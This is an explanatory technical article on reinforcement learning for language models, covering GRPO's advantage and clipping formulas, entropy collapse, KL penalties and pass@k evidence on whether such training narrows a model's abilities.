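# Entropy Collapse and Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models, and Whether Richer Feedback Helps

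## How is a language model trained by reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own output. The model writes several answers to a question, a program or another model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Developers apply it after pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text from the web. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) reproduces a SemiAnalysis estimate that pre-training fell from 67% to 7% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined computing power between early 2024 and late 2026, while reinforcement learning and other post-training rose from 5% to 55%.

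Reinforcement learning for language models has two recurring problems. As training goes on, the model's answers to a given question grow more alike, which researchers usually discuss as entropy collapse. On hard tasks, the reward can also be sparse, meaning that correct answers are so rare that the scores carry almost no information. Many proposed remedies add richer feedback to the score, such as hints, scores for individual steps, written criticism, or corrections from a copy of the model that has more information. Researchers disagree on whether richer feedback relieves both problems or gives the model more to learn from but makes its answers less varied.

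### From prompt to reward

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the network computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Alibaba's Qwen3 models have a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens (Robert and Qader, 2026, *One Symptom, Three Levers*). The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process until the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. Because each token is drawn at random, the same prompt can give different answers on different runs.

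In reinforcement learning, the model is called a *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next token. One complete attempt at a prompt during training is called a *rollout*.

The reward comes once the rollout is finished. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check compares the final answer with a known one, or runs the generated code against a test suite, and returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) traces the term to the Tülu 3 training recipe and the method's popularity to the model DeepSeek-R1. The checks are not always accurate. For example, a checker that compares strings may reject "0.5" where the key has "1/2". The paper cites an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted from 53.8% to 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to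 the reference.

### The update

Training changes the network's parameters, billions of numbers that the literature writes together as θ. The basic rule is the policy gradient:

Δθ ∝ A · ∇θ log πθ(token | prompt and earlier tokens)

Here πθ(token | …) is the probability that the model gave to the token it drew, and ∇θ gives the direction of parameter change that would raise the logarithm of that probability fastest. The *advantage*, A, measures how much better the attempt did than some baseline. If A is positive, the parameters move in that direction and the token becomes more likely in that context. If A is negative, they move the opposite way. The algorithm adds up these terms over all tokens of all rollouts in a batch, takes a small step, and generates new rollouts with the changed model. The formula only raises or lowers the probability of tokens that the model drew, and doesn't specify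 what a better token would have been.

The baseline is there to reduce noise. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows that subtracting a baseline which does not depend on the chosen token leaves the average update unchanged and makes single updates less erratic. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), obtains its baseline from a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, which estimates the expected reward at every token. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek did away with that network in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Their method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt and uses the group's average reward as the baseline:

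Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model produces eight rollouts for one problem and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25. Subtracting it from each reward gives +0.75 for each correct rollout and −0.25 for each wrong one. Dividing by the standard deviation, √(0.25 × 0.75) or about 0.433, gives +1.73 and −0.58. The eight values sum to zero, since 2 × 1.73 equals 6 × 0.58 up to rounding.

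GRPO then gives every token of a rollout the same advantage. If a correct rollout has 400 tokens, each one gets +1.73, including the decisive step, the commas, and any false start that the model later abandoned. If the first 300 tokens of a wrong rollout were sound, each of them still gets −0.58. Working out which parts of an attempt caused its success or failure is called *credit assignment*, and GRPO relies on averaging over many rollouts to do this. Credit assignment is harder in real rollouts because they can be much longer than the one in this example. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that answers from the small model Qwen3-1.7B average more than 18,000 tokens on competition mathematics.

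Some variants skip the division by the standard deviation. The best known is Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), which also drops a factor in the original formula that divides each token's contribution by the length of its rollout. The choice changes how much weight hard and easy problems get:

| Correct out of 8 | Advantage without division (correct / wrong) | Advantage with division (correct / wrong) |
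| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +0.875 / −0.125 | +2.65 / −0.38 |
| 2 | +0.75 / −0.25 | +1.73 / −0.58 |
| 4 | +0.50 / −0.50 | +1.00 / −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.125 / −0.875 | +0.38 / −2.65 |

Division strengthens the signal wherever nearly all rollouts agree. Lambert's textbook describes this as a bias, and also points out that a lone success among failures may be exactly the attempt most worth learning from. (When all eight rewards are equal, every advantage is zero under either formula.)

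One more part of the mechanism matters later. Generating rollouts is expensive, so developers often take several update steps, commonly one to four, on the same batch. After the first step the model has changed and no longer matches the version that wrote the rollouts. GRPO, like PPO before it, therefore tracks for each token the ratio

ρ = πθ(token) / πold(token)

between its current probability and its probability at the time of sampling, and maximizes

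min( ρ·A , clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

where "clip" cuts ρ off at the two bounds. Take ε = 0.2 and a token that had probability 0.10 when the model drew it. With a positive advantage, the token keeps receiving an upward push until its probability reaches 0.12, and after that its own term contributes nothing more. With a negative advantage the downward push stops at 0.08. Clipping removes the push only from a token that has already moved far enough in the intended direction. It does not hold the probability in place, because updates to other tokens change the same parameters. And if developers take just one step per batch, as the DeepSeek team did in *DeepSeekMath*, ρ equals one throughout and the clip never acts.

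### Three kinds of variety

Token entropy measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are at one position:

H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. With three tokens at probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the terms are 0.250, 0.322 and 0.230, which add up to about 0.80 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Three equally likely tokens would give 1.10 nats, the maximum for three. Probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.11. During training, researchers plot the average of H over the positions of a response and over many prompts, as *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) defines it. *Entropy collapse* is a rapid fall of this average towards zero, and the update rule itself tends to cause it.

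Entropy takes little compute to measure, but it describes single tokens rather than whole answers. A model may have high entropy because it spreads its probability over many wordings of one method. It may also have low average entropy because it is nearly certain of every token except an early one, where it chooses between two different methods. To test whether variety is useful, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled attempts is correct, averaged over a set of problems. Pass@1 is ordinary average accuracy. The usual way to estimate pass@k comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper on OpenAI's Codex model. This method samples n attempts at each problem, counts the c correct ones, and computes the chance that k attempts picked from the n without replacement include at least one correct attempt.

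pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For the eight rollouts above, pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 0.79. Substituting the observed success rate for p in 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ gives 0.68, and this method underestimates pass@k on average.

Two models with the same pass@1 of 50% can differ greatly in pass@16. If one solves half the problems on every attempt and never solves the rest, its pass@16 is still 50%. If the other solves each problem on half of its attempts, its pass@16 is above 99.9%. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, define *functional diversity* as the rate at which additional samples solve problems that earlier samples did not, and measure it by the slope of the pass@k curve. They use *semantic diversity* to mean differences in strategy rather than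 wording. Strategies are hard to measure in general, so they built a task where strategies can be counted. Models had to find paths through graphs whose branches consist of birds, fruits and other categories, and the score was the number of distinct categories that appeared in 64 sampled paths.

In practice, these measures don't always change together. When Nicolicioiu and colleagues added a diversity bonus to GRPO on the graph task, the paths became clearly more varied, but token entropy did not distinguish the two versions. On science questions, models trained by a form of self-distillation had higher token entropy but lower functional diversity than GRPO models. An entropy curve alone is therefore weak evidence about variety in either of the other senses.

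### KL divergence and distillation

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution P is from another, Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P log(P/Q)

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero when they are identical, and it is not symmetric. Suppose a teacher model gives two continuations a probability of 0.5 each, while a student gives them 0.99 and 0.01. KL(teacher‖student), the *forward* KL, is 1.61 nats, and KL(student‖teacher), the *reverse* KL, is 0.64. As the student's probability for the second continuation approaches zero, the forward KL grows without limit, but the reverse KL approaches only 0.69. Minimizing the forward KL therefore pushes the student to cover every continuation that is likely under the teacher, while minimizing the reverse KL lets it settle on one.

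One use of KL divergence in this field is to keep the model close to a frozen reference copy of itself during training. The original GRPO formula does this by subtracting a penalty for drifting away from the copy. According to Lambert's textbook, the DeepSeek team weighted that penalty at 0.04, and many later recipes for reasoning models have removed it.

The other use is distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's next-token probabilities. A 0-or-1 reward gives a single number for a whole attempt, whereas a teacher gives a target for every token in the vocabulary at every position. In the simplest form, the student trains on text it did not write. Robert and Qader explain that because such a student has trained only on correct beginnings, it drifts off course once it makes a mistake of its own. *On-policy distillation* avoids this by having the student write the rollout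 and the teacher score each token. The teacher is usually a stronger model, but in *self-distillation* it is the same model with extra information in its prompt, such as a correct solution or an error message. This *privileged information* is available during training but not when people use the model.

### Reading the results

Much of the evidence on these methods comes from small models and small tests. The most common test is AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, which has thirty questions per year, so one question moves a score by 3.3 points. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models twenty times each, changing only the random seed, and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points in pass@1. They recommend averaging at least ten runs. On AIME 2024, the gains that several reinforcement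 learning methods had reported for 1.5-billion-parameter models were within the starting model's random variation.

Pass@k can be even noisier. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* lists three evaluations of an unchanged Qwen3-1.7B on AIME 2026. Average accuracy over eight samples was 35.0, 35.8 and 33.3%. Pass@8 varied more, at 53.3, 56.7 and 66.7%, and was highest in the run with the lowest average. Pass@k on mathematics can also mislead because, with enough samples, a model can reach the right number by faulty reasoning. To check for this, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, read the reasoning behind the rarest successes by hand and found at least one valid derivation for most of the problems they checked.

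Results also depend on the choice of model, and much of this research uses Alibaba's Qwen family. Gupta and Joshi recount that random rewards, which contain no information about correctness, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on the benchmark MATH-500 but did little or nothing for Llama and OLMo 2 models. The cause is disputed. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) attributes the gains to memorized answers that the training brings back out. Differences between model families are probably not the whole explanation. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes an experiment on two checkpoints of the same OLMo 2 model, taken shortly before and shortly after the start of a later training stage. They received identical rollouts and identical random rewards but ended up with different results. Whatever the cause, a gain that appears only on Qwen may come more from Qwen's earlier training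 than from the method being tested.

A model's mean score can rise while its answers become less varied. In the science-question experiments of Nicolicioiu and colleagues, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct reached an average pass@1 of 62.0% after GRPO and 69.1% after self-distillation from its own correct answers, but its pass@16 was higher after GRPO (84.0%) than after self-distillation (75.5%).

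## Why does this training make outputs less varied?

The policy gradient contains no term for variety, so entropy changes only as a side effect of making some tokens more likely and others less likely. Raising the probability of an already likely token lowers entropy, while raising that of an unlikely token increases it. Entropy falls in most training runs because the tokens that lead to reward are mostly ones the model already gave a high probability.

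### How one update changes entropy

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, put this into a formula, adapting a proof by Jiacai Liu. Take a single position in the text, where token a has the logit z(a) and the softmax function gives it the probability π(a). An update changes each logit by a small amount Δz(a). To a first approximation, entropy then changes by

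ΔH ≈ Σ (∂H/∂z(a)) · Δz(a)

where the sum runs over the vocabulary and ∂H/∂z(a) is the rate at which entropy changes as that one logit rises. Since the probabilities must add up to one, raising one logit by a small δ raises that token's log-probability by (1 − π(a))·δ and lowers every other token's by π(a)·δ. Substituting this into H = −Σ π log π and simplifying gives

∂H/∂z(a) = −π(a) · (log π(a) + H)

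Entropy is minus the average log-probability, so the bracket measures how far this token's log-probability lies above the average. Combining the two formulas gives

ΔH ≈ −Σ π(a) · (log π(a) − average log π) · Δz(a) = −Cov(log π(a), Δz(a))

The covariance weights each token by its probability. When the logits of likely tokens rise relative to those of unlikely ones, the covariance is positive and entropy falls.

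The size of Δz(a) depends on the training algorithm. Under the plain policy gradient, the average update changes a logit by η·π(a)·A(a), where η is the learning rate and A(a) the token's advantage. The factor π(a) is there because the model draws the token with that frequency. The *natural* policy gradient measures the size of a step by how far the probabilities move, not by how far the parameters move, and this removes the factor:

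plain: ΔH ≈ −η · Cov(log π, π·A)

natural: ΔH ≈ −η · Cov(log π, A)

Developers rarely use the natural gradient on language models because it is slow to compute. Cui and colleagues still worked with this form when they designed their methods for controlling entropy, reasoning that PPO similarly limits how far the policy moves.

Take the earlier example of three tokens with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Their log-probabilities are −0.36, −1.61 and −2.30, and the weighted average is −0.80. Suppose only the likely token earns a reward of 1. The average reward is 0.7, so the advantages are +0.3, −0.7 and −0.7, and the natural-gradient covariance is

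0.7 × 0.45 × 0.3 + 0.2 × (−0.81) × (−0.7) + 0.1 × (−1.50) × (−0.7) ≈ +0.31

With η = 0.1, the formula predicts that entropy will fall by 0.031 nats. Computing the new probabilities exactly shows it falling from 0.802 to 0.770, so the approximation is good for a step of this size. If only the rarest token earns the reward, the advantages are −0.1, −0.1 and +0.9, and the covariance is about −0.15, so entropy rises.

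| Only token that earns reward | Covariance, natural form | Covariance, plain form | Entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| probability 0.7 | +0.31 | +0.10 | falls |
| probability 0.2 | −0.16 | −0.07 | rises |
| probability 0.1 | −0.15 | −0.03 | rises |

In the natural form, rewarding a single token lowers entropy whenever the token's probability is above e^(−H), which is 0.45 here. In the plain form, entropy moves in the same direction, but rewarding a rare token raises it much less relative to how much rewarding a likely token lowers it, because the model seldom samples the rare token.

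About two thirds of the +0.31 comes from pushing the two unlikely tokens down, and the other third from pushing the likely one up. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) makes the general point that negative updates to low-probability tokens can also sharpen the distribution.

### Why likely tokens usually gain

A pre-trained model is usually fairly well *calibrated* on the tasks that developers choose for this training, meaning that it gives correct answers higher probability than wrong ones. The advantage is then positive mostly where the log-probability is already high. In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) derive a more general version of the formula that allows for parameters shared between tokens. They also conclude that entropy falls if the starting model is well calibrated to the reward, even when the algorithm takes only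 one step per batch.

Cui and colleagues measured the covariance while training Qwen2.5-7B with one-step GRPO, treating each whole response as a single action. It was large at first, when entropy was falling fastest, then settled at a lower level but stayed positive throughout. It was larger on easy problems than on hard ones, where the model's most probable answers are less reliably the right ones. They also looked at single tokens, using the product of each token's deviations from the average log-probability and the average advantage. In the first training step the mean of this product was 0.003 over all tokens but 5.65 over the top 0.02%, so a very small share of tokens accounts for much of the effect. (Their control methods, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, restrict the updates to such tokens.)

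Later tests support the link between logit changes and entropy better than the link between a token's advantage and its logit change. Yu and colleagues computed the covariance from the actual logit changes between successive checkpoints. It correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall in 95.5% of cases, excluding a run that had broken down. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, instead computed the covariance from advantages, as in the plain and natural formulas, and found only weak correlations with the entropy change from step to step. They suspect the optimizer is the cause, because the derivation assumes that each parameter moves in proportion to its gradient, whereas AdamW, the standard optimizer, rescales each parameter's step using a running record of past gradients. A token's advantage is therefore only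 a rough guide to how its logit will move, and the formula explains the direction of the entropy trend better than it predicts individual steps.

### Entropy and accuracy during training

Cui and colleagues trained eleven base models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming. The models came from four families (Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek-Math). The training algorithms were GRPO, RLOO, REINFORCE++ and PRIME, which estimate the advantage in different ways, and by default they had no KL penalty. In every run, entropy dropped sharply at the start and then kept declining towards zero, while accuracy rose quickly and levelled off. Averaged over eleven runs of 2,400 update steps, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the accuracy gain came in the first 200 steps. By step 800 the figures were 94% and 93%.

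Plotting accuracy R against entropy H gave a curve of the form

R = −a · exp(H) + b

with two constants, a and b, fitted for each model and dataset. The constants were about the same for GRPO, RLOO and PRIME, and within the Qwen2.5 family they varied smoothly with model size. From the first 36 steps of a run, the fitted curve predicted accuracy over the next 200 with an average error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming.

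At zero entropy the formula gives R = b − a, which Cui and colleagues describe as a ceiling on performance. With made-up values of a = 0.2 and b = 0.7, the ceiling is 50%. Accuracy would be 37% at an entropy of 0.5 and 48% at 0.1, so a model whose entropy had fallen to 0.1 could gain only two more percentage points.

The curve is useful for forecasting where an undisturbed run will end, but it is weak evidence that a model must lose entropy to gain accuracy. Entropy and accuracy both change quickly early in a run and then level off, so a smooth curve will relate them whether or not one causes the other. Changing the entropy and measuring the effect on accuracy is a stricter test. Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an adjustable entropy bonus that kept entropy around its starting value of 0.37. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and ended higher than without the bonus. In another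 run, which used only tokens with zero or negative advantage, entropy ended at 0.88, more than twice its starting value, yet average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 20.4% to 42.7%. A curve with a positive a cannot fit this result, because it predicts that accuracy falls as entropy rises.

Cui and colleagues limit their claim. They note that other groups saw different entropy patterns with other models or with off-policy training data, and they found no relationship between entropy and performance once they intervened on entropy. They attribute any ceiling to how entropy behaves in these models, not to an inherent limit of reinforcement learning. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, a 2025 paper, derives the same form of curve under idealized assumptions, including a particular schedule of shrinking learning rates and a final model that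 earns the full reward. A curve of this shape can therefore end at perfect accuracy, and any lower ceiling has to come from the fitted constants.

### What makes entropy fall faster

Jin and colleagues attribute most of the entropy collapse to tokens with positive advantage. A positive advantage raises the probability of the token the model drew and lowers the probability of all the others. Most drawn tokens were already likely, so these updates concentrate probability where it was already high. A negative advantage lowers the drawn token's probability and moves it to the alternatives. Lowering an *unlikely* token sharpens the distribution, as noted earlier, but unlikely tokens are a small minority of any rollout. GRPO gives every token of a failed rollout the same negative advantage, and most of those tokens were likely when the model drew them.

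To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on tokens selected by their advantage, with four updates per batch. Entropy ended at 0.015 when they used only tokens with zero or positive advantage, and at 0.88 when they used only those with zero or negative advantage. Ordinary GRPO ended at 0.018, almost as low as the positive-only run. But leaving out the positive tokens lowered average accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks by about two points compared with ordinary GRPO. On programming and instruction-following tasks, average pass@64 was 55.3% before training, 52.5% after ordinary GRPO and 44.3% after training without the positive tokens.

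Entropy also falls faster with more update steps on each batch. In the same study, GRPO ended with an entropy of 0.118 with one update per batch, 0.023 with two and 0.018 with four, while average accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks improved by less than one point. Narrow training data also lowers entropy. With one update per batch, training on 616 problems drawn from a few clusters of similar problems reduced entropy to 0.024, compared with 0.118 for the full set of about 17,000.

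Calibration worsens as entropy collapses. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave its correct responses clearly higher average log-probabilities than its wrong ones. After GRPO, both kinds of response were more probable and the gap between them was smaller. A negative entropy bonus, which speeds up the collapse, increased overconfidence, while a positive bonus reduced it. So good initial calibration helps drive entropy down, and calibration then gets worse as entropy falls. Jin and colleagues saw a similar loss of calibration in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. But in that model, training only on tokens with zero or negative advantage still raised the average probability of both correct and wrong responses, which their account of positive and negative tokens does not predict.

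Some of the collapse comes from rounding. Many training systems store log-probabilities in BF16, a 16-bit number format with few significant digits. For magnitudes between 4 and 8, BF16 can represent only multiples of 1/32. A token with a probability of 0.7% has a log-probability of about −5, so the stored value can be off by up to 1/64. GRPO computes the ratio ρ from the difference of two such rounded numbers, and Petrenko and colleagues prove that the rounding makes ρ too large on average. Tokens with positive advantage then reach the upper clipping bound too early, which holds back unlikely tokens that should become more likely, and tokens with negative advantage reach the lower bound too late.

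The effect can be large enough that removing it makes entropy rise instead of fall. Petrenko and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks that require using software tools, with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that has a higher upper clipping bound. Entropy collapsed under the usual settings but rose after they removed the rounding and switched training to FP16, a 16-bit format with more significant digits. They conclude that some published cases of collapse may have been numerical artifacts. Rounding cannot be the whole cause, because entropy also fell when Cui and colleagues made only one update per batch, and clipping has no effect in that setting.

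### The optimum under a KL penalty

The formulas so far describe single steps. A different picture emerges from asking which policy would score best if training could run to perfection. With a KL penalty of weight β, the quantity to maximize is

J(π) = average reward − β · KL(π‖π₀)

where π₀ is the starting model and π now gives probabilities of whole answers y. Define a new distribution

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

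in which Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this into J gives

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π‖π*)

The first term does not depend on π, and the second is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the starting model as a prior belief, the reward as evidence and π* as the updated belief.

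If two answers have the same reward, their exponential factors cancel, so π* keeps their original ratio. Suppose the starting model gives one correct answer a probability of 30%, another correct answer 10%, and wrong answers 60% in total. With β = 0.1, the optimum gives the correct answers 75% and 25%, and wrong answers less than 0.01%. The ratio between the correct answers is still three to one, but entropy falls from 0.90 to 0.56 nats if the wrong answers count as a single outcome. Nicolicioiu and colleagues checked this on a toy problem with 100 possible actions in four blocks, two of which earned a reward. GRPO with any non-zero KL penalty covered both rewarded blocks.

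### Why the policy narrows anyway

Many recipes set β to zero, and π* then no longer applies. With a 0-or-1 reward, every mixture of correct answers scores equally well, so the objective does not preserve the original ratio between them. The ratio after training depends on the updates.

GRPO's plain gradient tends to widen any gap in probability between equally good answers. Suppose each answer is a single token, and X (probability 0.50) and Y (0.05) are both correct. Advantages sum to zero within a group, so in the first step the net change to an answer's logit is proportional to its advantage times the number of times it appears. In a group of eight rollouts, Y is missing 66% of the time, and X then gains on it. If X appears four times and Y once, X's logit rises four times as much. Y gains on X only in the rare groups where it appears more often. The natural gradient would change both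 logits equally and preserve the ratio of their probabilities. Even two answers that start out equally likely can become unequal by chance, and the plain gradient then amplifies the difference.

Even small differences in reward matter, because their effect compounds during training. Under the natural gradient, the log of the ratio between two answers' probabilities changes at each step by the learning rate η times the difference in their rewards, so the ratio grows exponentially with the number of steps. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards collapse to the objective of maximizing average reward, and argues that a KL penalty only opposes this pressure and needs careful tuning.

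How well the penalty works depends on β. At the optimum, a reward difference of ΔR between two answers multiplies the original ratio of their probabilities by exp(ΔR/β). Suppose a formatting bonus gives one of two correct answers an extra 0.01. With β = 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, the ratio changes by a factor of 1.28. With β = 0.001, the value used for DeepSeek-R1 according to *ARMOR* (2026), it changes by a factor of about 22,000.

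Even a strict 0-or-1 reward can produce such differences, because one method may succeed more often than another. Suppose the starting model uses two methods equally often, and they succeed 90% and 80% of the time. For small β, the ideal policy would keep only the successful attempts, so it would use the methods in a ratio of nine to eight. But a real network may be unable to predict which attempts will succeed. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that when the network cannot reach the ideal policy, a small β favours whichever reachable policy has the higher success rate, however far it is from the starting model. If the network can change only how often it uses each method, the best ratio of the stronger method to the weaker one is exp(0.1/β). This is about twelve to one at β = 0.04, and at β = 0.001 the weaker method practically disappears.

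The usual penalty does little to prevent this because it is a reverse KL, which lets the policy settle on one of several likely answers. Dropping one of two equally common methods increases the penalty by at most 0.69 nats, or 0.028 units of reward at β = 0.04. In the example, dropping the weaker method raises average reward by 0.05, which is more than the added penalty.

A forward KL penalizes missing answers, but it also fails to keep outputs varied when β is small enough. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that under a forward KL, all strategies except the best have a combined share of at most β(1 − ν)/ΔR, where ν is the best strategy's share in the reference model and ΔR is its lead in reward over the runner-up. For the two methods above at β = 0.001, the weaker one's share is at most 0.5%.

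*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) goes further and describes the loss of diversity as the natural result of optimizing the KL-regularized objective correctly. This is consistent with the result that π* keeps the starting model's probability ratio between equally rewarded answers. If the starting model gives one correct answer a thousand times the probability of another, so does the optimum, and once the wrong answers are gone, nearly all the probability is on the more likely one. A KL penalty can at best preserve the variety among correct answers that the starting model had.

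## Does lower entropy mean the model has lost useful ability?

Entropy can fall because the model has learned to avoid certain mistakes, or because it has stopped using correct methods that it would need on harder problems. Both can happen in the same training run, and an entropy curve does not distinguish between them.

Yu and colleagues make the distinction exact with an identity for the entropy of whole responses to a problem. If p is the chance that a response is correct, then

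H(responses) = H(correct or wrong) + p · H(correct responses) + (1 − p) · H(wrong responses)

The first term is the uncertainty about whether the response will be correct. The other two measure the variety among correct responses and among wrong ones. Suppose a model has ten equally likely responses, two correct and eight wrong. The entropy is 0.50 + 0.14 + 1.66 = 2.30 nats, and most of it comes from the variety of wrong responses. If training leaves only two equally likely responses, entropy falls to 0.69 nats, whether both are correct or only one is. If both are correct, the model is always right and still has both solutions. If only one is correct, the model is wrong half the time and has lost a solution.

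### Base models catch up over many attempts

The best-known evidence that training removes useful ability comes from Yue and colleagues. They compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models had higher pass@1, but the base models overtook them, typically after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 points higher than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

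In a more controlled experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 Omni-MATH problems, then tested it on 821 others and on MATH-500, which is easier.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH test, pass@1 | Omni-MATH test, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
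| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, during which pass@256 barely fell. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 on the Omni-MATH test rose by 3.2 points and pass@256 fell by 4.4 points.

Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model quicker to find solutions it could already produce but does not teach it new ones. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of them among those 23. The base model also gave high probability to the trained model's responses to two sample problems. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, raised the whole pass@k curve.

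Low entropy during sampling explains only part of the narrowing. Raising a model's *temperature*, the number that divides its logits before the softmax, makes its output more random. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's at large k.

### What pass@k can show

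A model can still produce a correct solution after its pass@k drops, because the softmax function always gives that solution some probability. If the model solves a problem on 1% of attempts, it has a 92% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts. If it solves the problem on 0.01% of attempts, the chance is 2.5%. Such a drop matters when a test suite or proof checker can pick the one correct attempt out of hundreds. It also matters for further reinforcement learning, which can only reward solutions that the model still samples. It matters much less to someone who asks a question once.

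Showing that two pass@k curves cross is also harder than it looks, because the estimates for neighbouring values of k reuse the same attempts. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, counts a crossing as established only if the trained model is significantly ahead at some k and significantly behind at a larger one. Yang tested nine public models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used, with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per response. One narrowly met this standard, and none did after a correction for the number of tests. These results are weak evidence that the crossings are unreal, because a test of this size can easily miss a real one. For ProRL-1.5B, one of the nine, Yang calculates that it would confirm a real crossing only 14% of the time.

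The result can depend on the token limit. Base models often write longer responses, so a tight limit cuts off more of their attempts, which then count as wrong. At 8,000 tokens, the base model of DeepScaleR-1.5B hit the limit on 30.6% of attempts and DeepScaleR itself on 12.2%, and the curves did not cross. On the same problems, they crossed visibly at 16,000 tokens, and the crossing became statistically significant at 32,000.

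Yang then tested four models with the 32,000-token limit on 1,060 competition problems that were not in DeepScaleR's training set. Two models with 1.5 billion parameters, DeepScaleR and ProRL, led their base model by 7.6 and 11.4 points at k = 1 but trailed it by about 2 points at k = 128. ProRL's result is notable because its developers argue that prolonged training expands the range of problems a model can solve. Of two models with 7 billion parameters, AceReason stayed ahead of its base model at every k up to 128, and Skywork-OR1 ended level with its own. So at these values of k, the loss is small and occurs in only some models. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) argues that every gain in pass@1 comes with a loss in pass@k. AceReason's lead does not refute this, since its base model could still overtake it beyond 128 attempts.

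### Where the losses occur

The losses come from a small number of problems. ProRL's base model solved each of two AIME 2024 problems on 14 of 128 attempts. After training, ProRL solved one of them on 105 attempts and the other on none. The success rate on hard problems rose on average. But DeepScaleR and ProRL each failed every attempt at 33 problems that the base model had solved at least once, and each solved only 11 or 12 that the base model never had.

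The trained models were confidently wrong on these lost problems. More than 99% of their responses ended normally with an answer, and over half gave the same wrong one. Yang gave ProRL the first 4,096 tokens of a correct base-model solution to each of nine such problems, but ProRL still reached the right answer only 17% of the time.

Most of the lost variety, however, is wrong answers. Yang trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO in four runs and counted the different final answers to each problem in 256 attempts. The average fell from 18.2 to between 4.0 and 4.4. A mathematics problem normally has one correct answer, so nearly all the missing answers were wrong. On 3,000 new problems, pass@1 rose by 23 points in one of the runs. From about 200 attempts per problem, all four trained models solved fewer problems than the base model, but the gap was only 10 to 17 problems at 4,096 attempts.

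Much of the damage seems avoidable by stopping training earlier. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes over a set of mathematics problems. Between the fifth and twentieth passes, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. They attribute this to the small number of rollouts per problem. If one of eight rollouts is correct, the estimated success rate is 12.5%, and pass@256 at that rate is already practically 100%. Further updates on that problem cannot raise it, but they still concentrate probability on the solutions the model samples most.

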